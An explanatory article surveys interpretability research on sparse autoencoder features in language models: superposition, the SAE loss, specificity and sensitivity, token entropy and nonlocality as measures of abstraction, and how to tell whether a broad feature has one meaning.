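# Do sparse autoencoder features in large language models stay monosemantic as they become more abstract?

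## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what does monosemantic mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit, together with its direction in the larger model's activity, is called a feature (some papers say "latent"). The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers find it appealing because a single feature often seems to have one meaning that a person can state. A feature is monosemantic if it activates when, and only when, one particular concept is present.

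How firmly anyone can establish that a feature is monosemantic depends on the concept. Suppose a feature seems to fire on Arabic script. Arabic letters occupy known ranges of Unicode, so a short program can run through millions of words and count how often the feature fires on anything else. A label such as "deception" or "reasoning" is harder to check because no list of characters identifies the text it describes. People can deceive without using any word for lying, and text that uses such words, such as a dictionary entry for "lie", need not be deceptive. A feature labeled "deception" might track deception, the vocabulary of accusation, or courtroom drama, and the text that activates it most strongly could look much the same in all three cases.

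### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the model computes an update from this list and adds it to the existing numbers. The list is called the residual stream, and its numbers are called activations. Each layer contains a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron computes a single number, also called its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

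Interpreting a model neuron by neuron often fails because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Concepts may instead correspond to directions that span many neurons, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per concept, with each weight giving how strongly that concept is present. The second, linear accessibility, is that each concept's strength can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activations. A sparse autoencoder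 relies on both claims.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more than *d* concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two. Features stored this way interfere, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but the interference does little harm when neighbours are seldom active together. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most *k* features are active at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions suffice to store *m* features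 and read them back linearly, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron is a single axis of the space and many concept directions would have a component along it. But neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as in Bricken and colleagues' example of one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

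Researchers were still debating neuron polysemanticity in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects superposition as the cause of the classic polysemantic examples and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. These results weaken the case for running autoencoders on MLP neurons more than the case for running them on the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't tie concepts to individual axes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in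 the residual stream.

### How the autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and their equations are typical. Let **x** be the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

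Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of **x**. The dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The feature fires when fᵢ is above zero. The number of features is the autoencoder's width, and it is usually many times the length of **x**. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

**x̂** = **c** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

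The vector **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, **c** is a learned constant vector, and Σᵢ means a sum over all features. Training adjusts every weight, direction and constant to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. The researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters. Without the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making activations tiny and directions long.

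A case with two activations and three features is small enough to do by hand. Set **c** to zero and let the directions be **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (0, 1) and **d**₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Let the encoder weights be **w**₁ = (1, −1), **w**₂ = (−1, 1) and **w**₃ = (1, 1), with constants 0, −1 and −2. For **x** = (3, 4):

- f₁ = ReLU(3 − 4 + 0) = 0
- f₂ = ReLU(−3 + 4 − 1) = 0
- f₃ = ReLU(3 + 4 − 2) = 5
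- **x̂** = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

One feature fires and the reconstruction is exact, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Three units of feature 1 and four of feature 2 would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but the loss would be 0 + 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, so training favours the single feature.

The penalty makes training pull activations below their correct values. In the same example, if f₃ drops from 5 to 4.95, the reconstruction error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495, so the total is 0.4975, lower than before. Two common variants avoid this. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations at each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), gives each feature a threshold below which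 it stays at zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature is monosemantic. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own feature, and still have no structure worth studying. If trained features are monosemantic, that is a by-product of sparsity, and researchers have to check for it after training.

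### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues tested how well a feature matches a proposed concept by checking its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. A fully monosemantic feature scores high on both, but a feature can score high on one and very low on the other. The table gives invented counts for two features labeled "deception", over 10,000 passages of which 100 contain deception.

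| | Fires, deception present | Fires, deception absent | Silent, deception present | Silent, deception absent | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 19 | 1 | 81 | 9,899 | 19/20 = 95% | 19/100 = 19% |
| Feature B | 95 | 805 | 5 | 9,095 | 95/900 = 11% | 95/100 = 95% |

Anyone who reads only the passages on which feature A fires will find deception in nearly all of them and will probably accept the label, without seeing the 81 deceptive passages that A missed. Perhaps A fires only where a narrator confesses to a lie, in which case it has a single meaning that is much narrower than its label. Feature B fires on nearly all the deceptive passages but also on many others. It could be polysemantic, or it could have one broader meaning, such as talk about trust. Both scores therefore depend on the description as well as the feature, and a bad score may result from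 a poor description. There is also some freedom in what to count as one concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe about neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

In practice, some features that look clean also have low sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, all from a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model write new passages similar to each feature's activating examples. For 82 of the features, at least half of the new passages did not activate the feature. This test is milder than the one in the table because it uses only text that resembles the known examples, whereas deception can take forms that resemble none of them.

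Interpretability researchers use "specificity" for what statisticians call precision. In statistics, specificity is the share of concept-free cases in which the detector doesn't fire. Feature B scores 92% by that measure (9,095 out of 9,900), but almost any feature that fires rarely would score high. Sensitivity has its usual statistical meaning and is also called recall. Gao and colleagues report precision and recall for the written explanation of a feature. They treat the explanation as the detector and the feature's firing as the thing to detect, which swaps the two quantities. In one of their examples, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but its explanation covers every "stop". The explanation therefore has good recall and poor precision, which in the terms used here means the feature has high specificity and low sensitivity for the concept "stop".

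### The one-layer result of 2023

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used about the simplest language model that has the problem, with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives formulas for the concepts behind a few features. The Arabic formula compares how likely a string is in Arabic script, judged by its Unicode characters, with how likely it is in the training data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the best Arabic feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The feature was less reliable at detecting every instance of Arabic. In a random sample it did not fire on five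 instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens the correlation between the feature and the formula was 0.74.

For DNA, the team modelled sequences as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and the feature's correlation with the resulting formula was 0.8. In all but two of the sampled disagreements, the feature was right and the formula was wrong, for instance because the sequence contained a space. A feature for base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, correlated with its formula at only 0.38, which the team attributed mostly to the formula being too broad. Even for concepts defined by a set of characters, someone had to read the disagreements to find out whether the feature or the formula was wrong.

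The team acknowledged that it picked these cases because they were easy to check. It gave text about fantasy games as an example of a feature that would be hard to capture with a simple formula. To judge more typical features, one author scored samples without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when one reads only their strongest examples. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 features and neurons.

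*Towards Monosemanticity* found that features matched their proposed meanings better when strongly active than when weakly active, and it concedes that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". One possible cause is that the learned direction is slightly off from the correct one. The paper argues that this matters less because large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. The argument is strong in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is close to proportional to its activation, but the paper admits it has no watertight version for deeper models. A specificity figure therefore means little without an activation threshold. The Arabic feature's specificity is 81% if every activation counts and 98% if only activations above 5 count, though the stricter threshold can only lower its sensitivity.

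None of these formulas helped with abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, where they reported features for deception, sycophancy and errors in code. They wrote that the comparison with a set of tokens does not generalise to more abstract features, so they asked another language model to rate how well each passage matched the feature's description. They demonstrated this method on features with straightforward interpretations, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

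## What makes one feature more abstract than another?

Templeton and colleagues called the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet "highly abstract", meaning that a feature can fire on the same concept in several languages, in images as well as text, and in concrete instances as well as general discussion. Other researchers call a feature abstract if it depends on a long stretch of context, or if its concept is a broad category such as "dog". A feature can be abstract in one of these senses and concrete in the others, so whether abstract features stay monosemantic may depend on which sense a researcher uses.

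### Three senses of abstraction

In one sense, a feature is more abstract when it responds to a concept in more surface forms, meaning the words, languages and media in which the concept can appear. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every version. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. The feature is very abstract in this sense, but as a category it is about as specific as a feature can be, because it stands for one particular bridge.

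A feature can also be abstract because its concept is impossible to detect without a lot of context. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the names of code functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" when earlier lines define `bar` as addition, or as a call to another function that does the adding, but not when they define it as multiplication. The name is the same in each case, so the activation must depend on the earlier lines. Another feature fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

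In the remaining sense, a feature is more abstract if it sits higher in a hierarchy of categories. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives the example of a parent feature for "dog" with a child feature for each breed. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a parent feature should fire whenever its child does, and usually at least as strongly. The feature for "tennis", for example, should fire whenever the feature for "tennis racket" does. We can't infer from a feature's height in the hierarchy whether it depends on context or has many surface forms. A feature that fired only on the English word "animal" would stand for a very broad category, but it would have a single surface form and a one-word lookup table could replace it.

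Psychologists have found a similar split in human concepts. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) compared two properties of more than 13,000 English nouns: how concrete they are, meaning how far people can perceive the thing through their senses, and how specific they are in a large dictionary of categories. "Banana" is more concrete than "justice", and "rocking chair" is more specific than "furniture". The two properties were only moderately correlated. *Beyond concreteness* gives the example of "restorative justice", which is more specific than "justice" but no easier to see or touch. People who call deception abstract may mean only that it is intangible, which no measure described below captures directly. The measures are still relevant to deception because it has no fixed vocabulary, so a feature for it would have to fire on many different words and depend on their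 context.

### Dependence on particular tokens

The simplest way to measure a feature's abstraction is to count the tokens it fires on. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the least abstract features, which fire on one word and its variants. They examined each feature's 20 strongest tokens and kept the feature if the second-strongest activation was at least 30% below the strongest, one word made up at least 60% of the 20 tokens, and the token was a whole word. In GPT-2 Small, an early open language model, 364 features met all three conditions, and 91% of them were in the first layer.

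Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a measure that applies to any feature, called token distribution entropy. They took the examples that activate a feature most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and divided by the total. Each token *v* then has a share *q*ᵥ of the feature's activation, and the entropy is:

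H = −Σᵥ qᵥ log₂ qᵥ

If a feature fires only on "Robert", that token's share of the activation is 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits. If a feature divides its activation equally among eight tokens, each share is 1/8 and log₂(1/8) = −3, so the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. Entropy also depends on how evenly the activation is divided. If one of the eight tokens gets 93% and the other seven get 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.56 bits.

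Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, paired a normalised version of the entropy with a token concentration ratio, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. A feature that spreads its activation evenly over 300 tokens has a ratio of 10%. The eight-token feature and the "Robert" feature both have a ratio of 100%, so the ratio is only useful for telling narrow features from broad ones.

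Measures of this kind also depend on how researchers built the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues found that single-token features were 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. Both are open models of similar size, but their autoencoders come from different families. The models differ in other ways too, but part of the gap comes from the detector. The Llama autoencoders use a converted activation function, which changes the activation patterns that the three conditions test. When the team instead compared each feature's direction with the model's own vectors for individual words, they found 2,872 single-token features in the Llama model. A difference in token entropy between two autoencoder families is therefore weak evidence that one family's features are more abstract.

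More fundamentally, these measures don't account for whether the tokens have the same meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) addressed this by holding the meaning fixed and changing the surface form. Serbian is useful here because its speakers write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, along with paraphrases, and recorded which features of the open model Gemma-3-27B were active at the end of each sentence. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one.

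| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only | 0.73 |
| Wording only | 0.63 |
| Language only | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | 0.39 |
| Alphabet, wording, language and meaning | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share almost no surface form, yet the sets of features they activate overlap three times as much as those of an unrelated pair. Some features must therefore follow the meaning across surface forms, although the overlap does not identify which ones. Karne selected individual features that had fired on both sentences and whose labels described content. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. Selecting features that had already fired in English and Russian inflates this gap, but it does not explain why they missed Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times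 as often as Latin Serbian. A feature can respond to a meaning in several languages and still miss it more often in a less familiar one.

### Feature nonlocality

Token entropy does not reflect context. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied had features for predicting biology nouns after the word "the" in text about biology. If such a feature fires only on "the", its token entropy is 0 bits, the same as for a feature that fires on every "the" and no other token. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposed feature nonlocality, a measure of how widely a feature's activation depends on the preceding text.

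To compute it, they find the 32 places in a body of text where the feature fires most strongly. For each one they take a window of 128 tokens ending with the token on which the feature fires. The model starts its work on each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, **e**ₜ for the token at position *t*. Lin and colleagues calculate the gradient of the feature's activation *f* with respect to each embedding, meaning the rate at which *f* changes as each number in the embedding changes. The squared length of the gradient is the influence of that position:

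J(t) = ‖∂f/∂**e**ₜ‖²

They divide each influence by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to 1, and take the entropy:

p(t) = J(t) / Σₛ J(s)

H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The feature's nonlocality is the average of H over the 32 windows. Suppose a window had four tokens, with influences of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and H would be 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. If one token had all the influence, H would be 0. With 128 tokens, the maximum is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, when every token has equal influence. Raising 2 to the power H gives a rough equivalent number of equally influential tokens, so 3 bits corresponds to an activation that depends equally on eight tokens.

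In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for people named Robert has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, equivalent to about two tokens. A feature for words that introduce relative clauses has about 3.1 bits, or between eight and nine tokens. A feature for hedging, the language people use to show they are unsure, has about 5.0 bits, or 32 tokens. Nearly all the influence is on the name itself for the "Robert" feature, but it spreads across the passage for the hedging feature.

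A feature's label is a poor guide to its nonlocality. An automated system labeled the hedging feature "conditional language and uncertainty expressions". Another feature in the same layer, labeled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", has a nonlocality of only 1.44 bits. As a possible explanation, Lin and colleagues give the example of two features labeled "beauty", one of which might fire on the word itself and the other on the description of a beautiful scene. By contrast, features with similar directions in the model's activation space tended to have similar nonlocality even when their labels had little in common.

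If nonlocality is a property of the feature, it should not change much with the text used to measure it. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality separately on Wikipedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Each nonlocality score comes from a limited number of windows, so even a perfectly stable feature would get slightly different scores each time. The figures in brackets correct for this noise.

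| Model | About a fifth of the way through the layers | About halfway | About four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 (0.89) | 0.80 (0.84) | 0.72 (0.81) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 (0.80) | 0.71 (0.78) | 0.67 (0.75) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 (0.67) | 0.40 (0.53) | 0.44 (0.56) |

The rankings are stable in Gemma and fairly stable in Qwen. In the middle of the Llama model, a feature that depends on long contexts in Wikipedia articles may well depend on short ones in code, so a single number describes the feature less well.

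### Abstraction and depth

Researchers often assume that features become more abstract in later layers, and nonlocality gives some support to this. In Gemma-2-2B, the average nonlocality of features rises through the first half of the model's 26 layers and levels off at around layers 13 to 16. Lin and colleagues found the same rise and plateau in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. However, the nonlocality of the residual stream as a whole follows much the same curve. Each layer lets the model bring in information from earlier tokens, so anything computed from a later layer is likely to depend on more of them, whether or not it represents an abstract concept. Comparing features within the same layer avoids this problem.

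Measures based on tokens give less consistent results. Heap and colleagues found that token distribution entropy rises from layer to layer in Pythia, a family of open models, but not in copies with randomised weights. Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning and found that token concentration was lowest and entropy highest in the middle layers, so features there depended least on particular tokens. Karne found that the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

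Ma and colleagues point out that late layers increasingly specialise in predicting the next token. This could explain why nonlocality plateaus while token entropy falls, because a late feature might depend on a long passage but fire on only a few tokens. Such a feature would be abstract in the context sense but not in the surface-form sense.

Individual features vary a great deal around these averages. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that selects layers separately for each token, and compares these selections across types of feature. Shallow layers made up 74.7% of the selections for features that stand for one semantic concept across different words, while deep layers made up the largest share, 40.1%, for features that track single tokens, syntax or noise. This is close to the opposite of the usual assumption that deeper layers hold more abstract features, so a feature's layer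 is not enough to establish how abstract it is.

### How well nonlocality matches other tests

Lin and colleagues checked nonlocality against two tests adapted from Ma and colleagues. They studied 100 features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model trained to reason in writing. These features fire more on the model's kind of reasoning than on other text. The first test, token injection, inserts a feature's strongest trigger words into text where the concept is absent. If the feature still fires, the words alone are enough to activate it. Across four layers, nonlocality correlated with the effect of injection at −0.39 to −0.46, so features that depend on more context tended to be harder to trigger with a few words.

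They also measured how robust a feature is to paraphrasing. For each passage that activates the feature, they wrote a paraphrase and a version with the same words in scrambled order. They then calculated how much of the original activation each version retained, after subtracting the activation on an unrelated text. Suppose the activation is 10 on the original, 6 on the paraphrase, 3 on the scrambled version and 1 on the unrelated text. The paraphrase retains (6 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 56%, and the scrambled version retains (3 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 22%. The robustness score is the median for paraphrases minus the median for scrambled versions, taken over many passages. If the medians matched this example, the score would be about 0.33. A negative score means that the feature depends more on the words than on what they mean together. Over 96 features, robustness had a correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality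 (p = 0.011).

Both correlations have the expected sign and are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. A rank correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in the rankings, and one of −0.46 for about 21%. In a random pair of one feature that injection triggers easily and one that it does not trigger, the untriggered one has the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two groups' averages differ by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits, and even the easily triggered features average more than 4 bits, well above the relative-clause feature in Gemma-2-2B. No fixed value therefore marks a feature as abstract, and nonlocality is more useful for comparing large groups of features than for judging a single one.

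The validation also covers only one model and features chosen for their association with reasoning, so it is not known whether the correlations hold for features labeled "deception" or "sycophancy". Lin and colleagues did rule out the simpler explanation that nonlocality merely reflects how strongly a feature fires on a list of typical reasoning words. Nonlocality had a weak negative correlation (−0.21) with a score of that kind. The gradient is also limited because it describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, while replacing a word is a large change that can affect the activation quite differently.

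### Why a high value does not show a single meaning

A feature that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has a token distribution entropy of 3 bits, whether those tokens are the word for "bridge" in eight languages or eight unrelated words. In the first case the feature has one meaning, and in the second it is polysemantic.

Heap and colleagues produced an extreme case of this in a control experiment. They ran a trained model but replaced each token's embedding with random noise, drawn afresh every time the token appeared. Words no longer had consistent representations, so there was little for a feature to track. An autoencoder trained on the resulting activations had features with consistently high entropy, because they fired on many different tokens. Written explanations of these features predicted their firing about as well as chance. Heap and colleagues therefore describe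 token distribution entropy as "not a direct measure" of abstractness. Some features of the normal trained model had both high entropy and good explanations. These are better candidates for abstract features with a single meaning, but their explanation scores distinguished them from the control's features, while their entropy did not.

A different weakness of nonlocality is that it doesn't show how many concepts a feature represents. Lin and colleagues calculate it separately for each window and average the results, so adding an unrelated trigger need not change it. A feature that fired on both "Robert" and "Tuesday" could have a nonlocality of about 1 bit, the same as one that fired only on "Robert". Similarly, a feature that fired on both hedging and descriptions of beautiful scenes could have 5 bits, the same as one that fired only on hedging.

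When abstraction is defined hierarchically, a measure of it can fail to distinguish abstract features from polysemantic ones. Grandien and colleagues, who worked with images, use a "monosemanticity score" that is high when the images on which a feature fires resemble one another. They count a parent feature as more abstract than its child if the parent's score is lower. This is reasonable for "tennis" and "tennis racket", since pictures of tennis vary more than pictures of rackets. But a feature that fired on both tennis rackets and pine cones would also have a low score, and so would count as abstract.

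Low nonlocality values are easier to interpret than high ones. If a feature's nonlocality is close to zero but its label describes something nobody could recognise from a word or two, the label is probably wrong. Lin and colleagues applied this reasoning to features that other researchers had used to defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

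## When does a broad feature have one meaning rather than several?

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they labeled "transit infrastructure". It fires on trains, ferries, bridges and tunnels, but also on wormholes (hypothetical shortcuts through space) and weakly on assembly instructions that specify which through-holes to use for which parts. The feature could have a single broad meaning, since all of these things help something get from one side to the other. It could also be a transport feature that happens to fire on a few unrelated inputs. Measures of abstraction such as token entropy and nonlocality could be the same in either case.

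### Why a shared label is weak evidence

A loose enough description fits almost any set of things. Trains and wormholes are both "ways to travel", through-holes fit with them under "passages", and pine cones fit with all three under "physical objects". Loosening a feature's label can only raise its specificity, because more of the firings count as correct. Every feature would score 100% if its label were "text". Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the transit feature's firings matched its label, and the strongest ones matched closely. "Passages" might have done just as well, so the ratings are weak evidence for either label.

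Labels that are too broad score badly on sensitivity. "Passages" also covers doorways, veins and drinking straws, so its score would be low if the feature didn't fire on them. However, a list can score well on both measures. "Trains, ferries, bridges, tunnels, wormholes and some through-holes" might match what the feature fires on very well without naming anything they have in common. We could rule out lists by requiring a short description, but how short a description can be depends on the available vocabulary. If English had a single word for trains and pine cones together, a feature that fired on both would have a one-word description.

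Automated descriptions sometimes turn into lists. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked at which features of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model fire on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The automated description of one of these features lists first-person pronouns, actions, and adverbs about the passage of time. The human label is "Words predicting me/myself/I ?". It describes a single effect on the next word instead of a list, and it explains why "my" and "wanted" might belong together. But the feature also makes "awhile" and "lately" more likely, which the human label doesn't cover.

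### Predicting new cases

A label is better supported if it predicts how the feature will respond to text that nobody consulted when writing it. The transit feature has at least three plausible short descriptions, and they make different predictions:

| New text | "Transit infrastructure" | "A crossing that traffic has to squeeze through" | "A passage through something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus depot | Fires | Silent | Silent |
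| A mountain pass | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| A drinking straw | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The strongest examples give some support to the middle description. All five excerpts that Templeton and colleagues print mention a bridge, a tunnel or an aqueduct, and two call it a choke point. Five excerpts are too few to be conclusive, but they show that a narrower label than "transit infrastructure" could fit the strongest activations at least as well.

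How much the through-holes count against a label depends on why the feature fires on them only weakly. Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why features in general become less specific at low activations. Activation strength might track the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature might fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas. The autoencoder might also have separated its features imperfectly, other features might be interfering, or the label might be slightly wrong.

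If the feature fires on through-holes because they resemble tunnels, then through-holes are a marginal case of one graded meaning, but if it fires because of interference, they are not part of its meaning. A random sample of weak firings would help distinguish these explanations, because most of the sample should be related ideas under the first and unrelated text under the second. A single example that researchers chose as an illustration can't do this, especially since people easily find connections when they look for them.

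A narrower description sometimes predicts better than a broad one. Another feature that fires on "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* sentence has an automated description about physical actions that involve force or effort, which doesn't fit "growing grim about the mouth". Grindrod read the feature's strongest examples, which include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and suggested that it fires on verbs applied to parts of the body. This description is about as short as the old one and fits the *Moby-Dick* sentence. But Grindrod already knew about that sentence, so the description still needs testing on others.

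Requiring a description that people can state may also be too strict, because a model might use concepts that people have no words for. Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by giving them board positions to solve instead of explanations. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to judge how completely. A language model feature for such a concept could have a single meaning even if its examples seemed unrelated to people who read them.

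However, one could use this argument to excuse any polysemantic feature. A test based on Kim's method could guard against this. People who have studied examples of a real concept should be able to sort new examples correctly, even if they can't state the rule. The new examples would have to differ in kind from the old ones, because otherwise people could pass the test for "trains or pine cones" by learning each half separately.

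### Common causes and common effects

Researchers can look for a common cause of a feature's firings inside the model, rather than for a description of them. For the transit feature, they would take texts about a train, a wormhole and a through-hole, and trace which earlier parts of the model made the feature fire on each. If one earlier representation of crossing drove all three firings, that would be good evidence for a single meaning. If the firings came from three mechanisms with nothing in common, the feature would more likely be polysemantic.

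However, separate causes do not prove that a feature has several meanings. A feature for bridges in eight languages has to start from eight different words, and a "dog" feature might take its input from a separate detector for each breed. Whether a feature seems to have one meaning or several therefore depends partly on how far back its causes are traced. A common cause can also be just a shared word rather than a shared idea. "Wormhole" and "through-hole" both contain "hole", and physicists also call a wormhole an Einstein–Rosen bridge, so the feature might fire on some of these texts only because of the words they share.

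Another criterion is whether a feature has the same effect on the output across contexts. When Templeton and colleagues set the transit feature to five times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. This result fits the labels "transit infrastructure", "crossings" and "bridges" equally well. It also does not show whether the feature has the same effect in a text about trains as in assembly instructions.

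A feature adds the same direction to the reconstruction whenever it is active, scaled by its activation. Even a feature for both trains and pine cones would do this, so if that were enough to give a feature one meaning, every feature would have one. A criterion based on a feature's effect is useful only if it includes what later layers do with that direction.

The most important criterion depends on how the feature will be used. Using a feature to detect deception requires a description that predicts when it fires. If the goal is to change the model's behaviour, the feature needs to have the same effect across contexts, and what normally triggers it may not matter.

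### The 2026 studies of neurons

Several studies in late 2026 re-examined neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Although they studied neurons rather than autoencoder features, they show that whether something counts as having one meaning can depend on the criterion used. The classic example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The older account, as in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that two unrelated features happened to end up on one neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This explanation is better than a loose label because it can be tested. Other V shapes should activate the neuron, and a cat seen from an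 angle that hides the V should not.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from one trigger to a related one, then to another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, so the mixture is not arbitrary, but a chain of such steps can connect almost anything. The transit feature could have extended from trains to bridges, then to passages, and then to through-holes. That history would explain its triggers without identifying one concept that predicts them.

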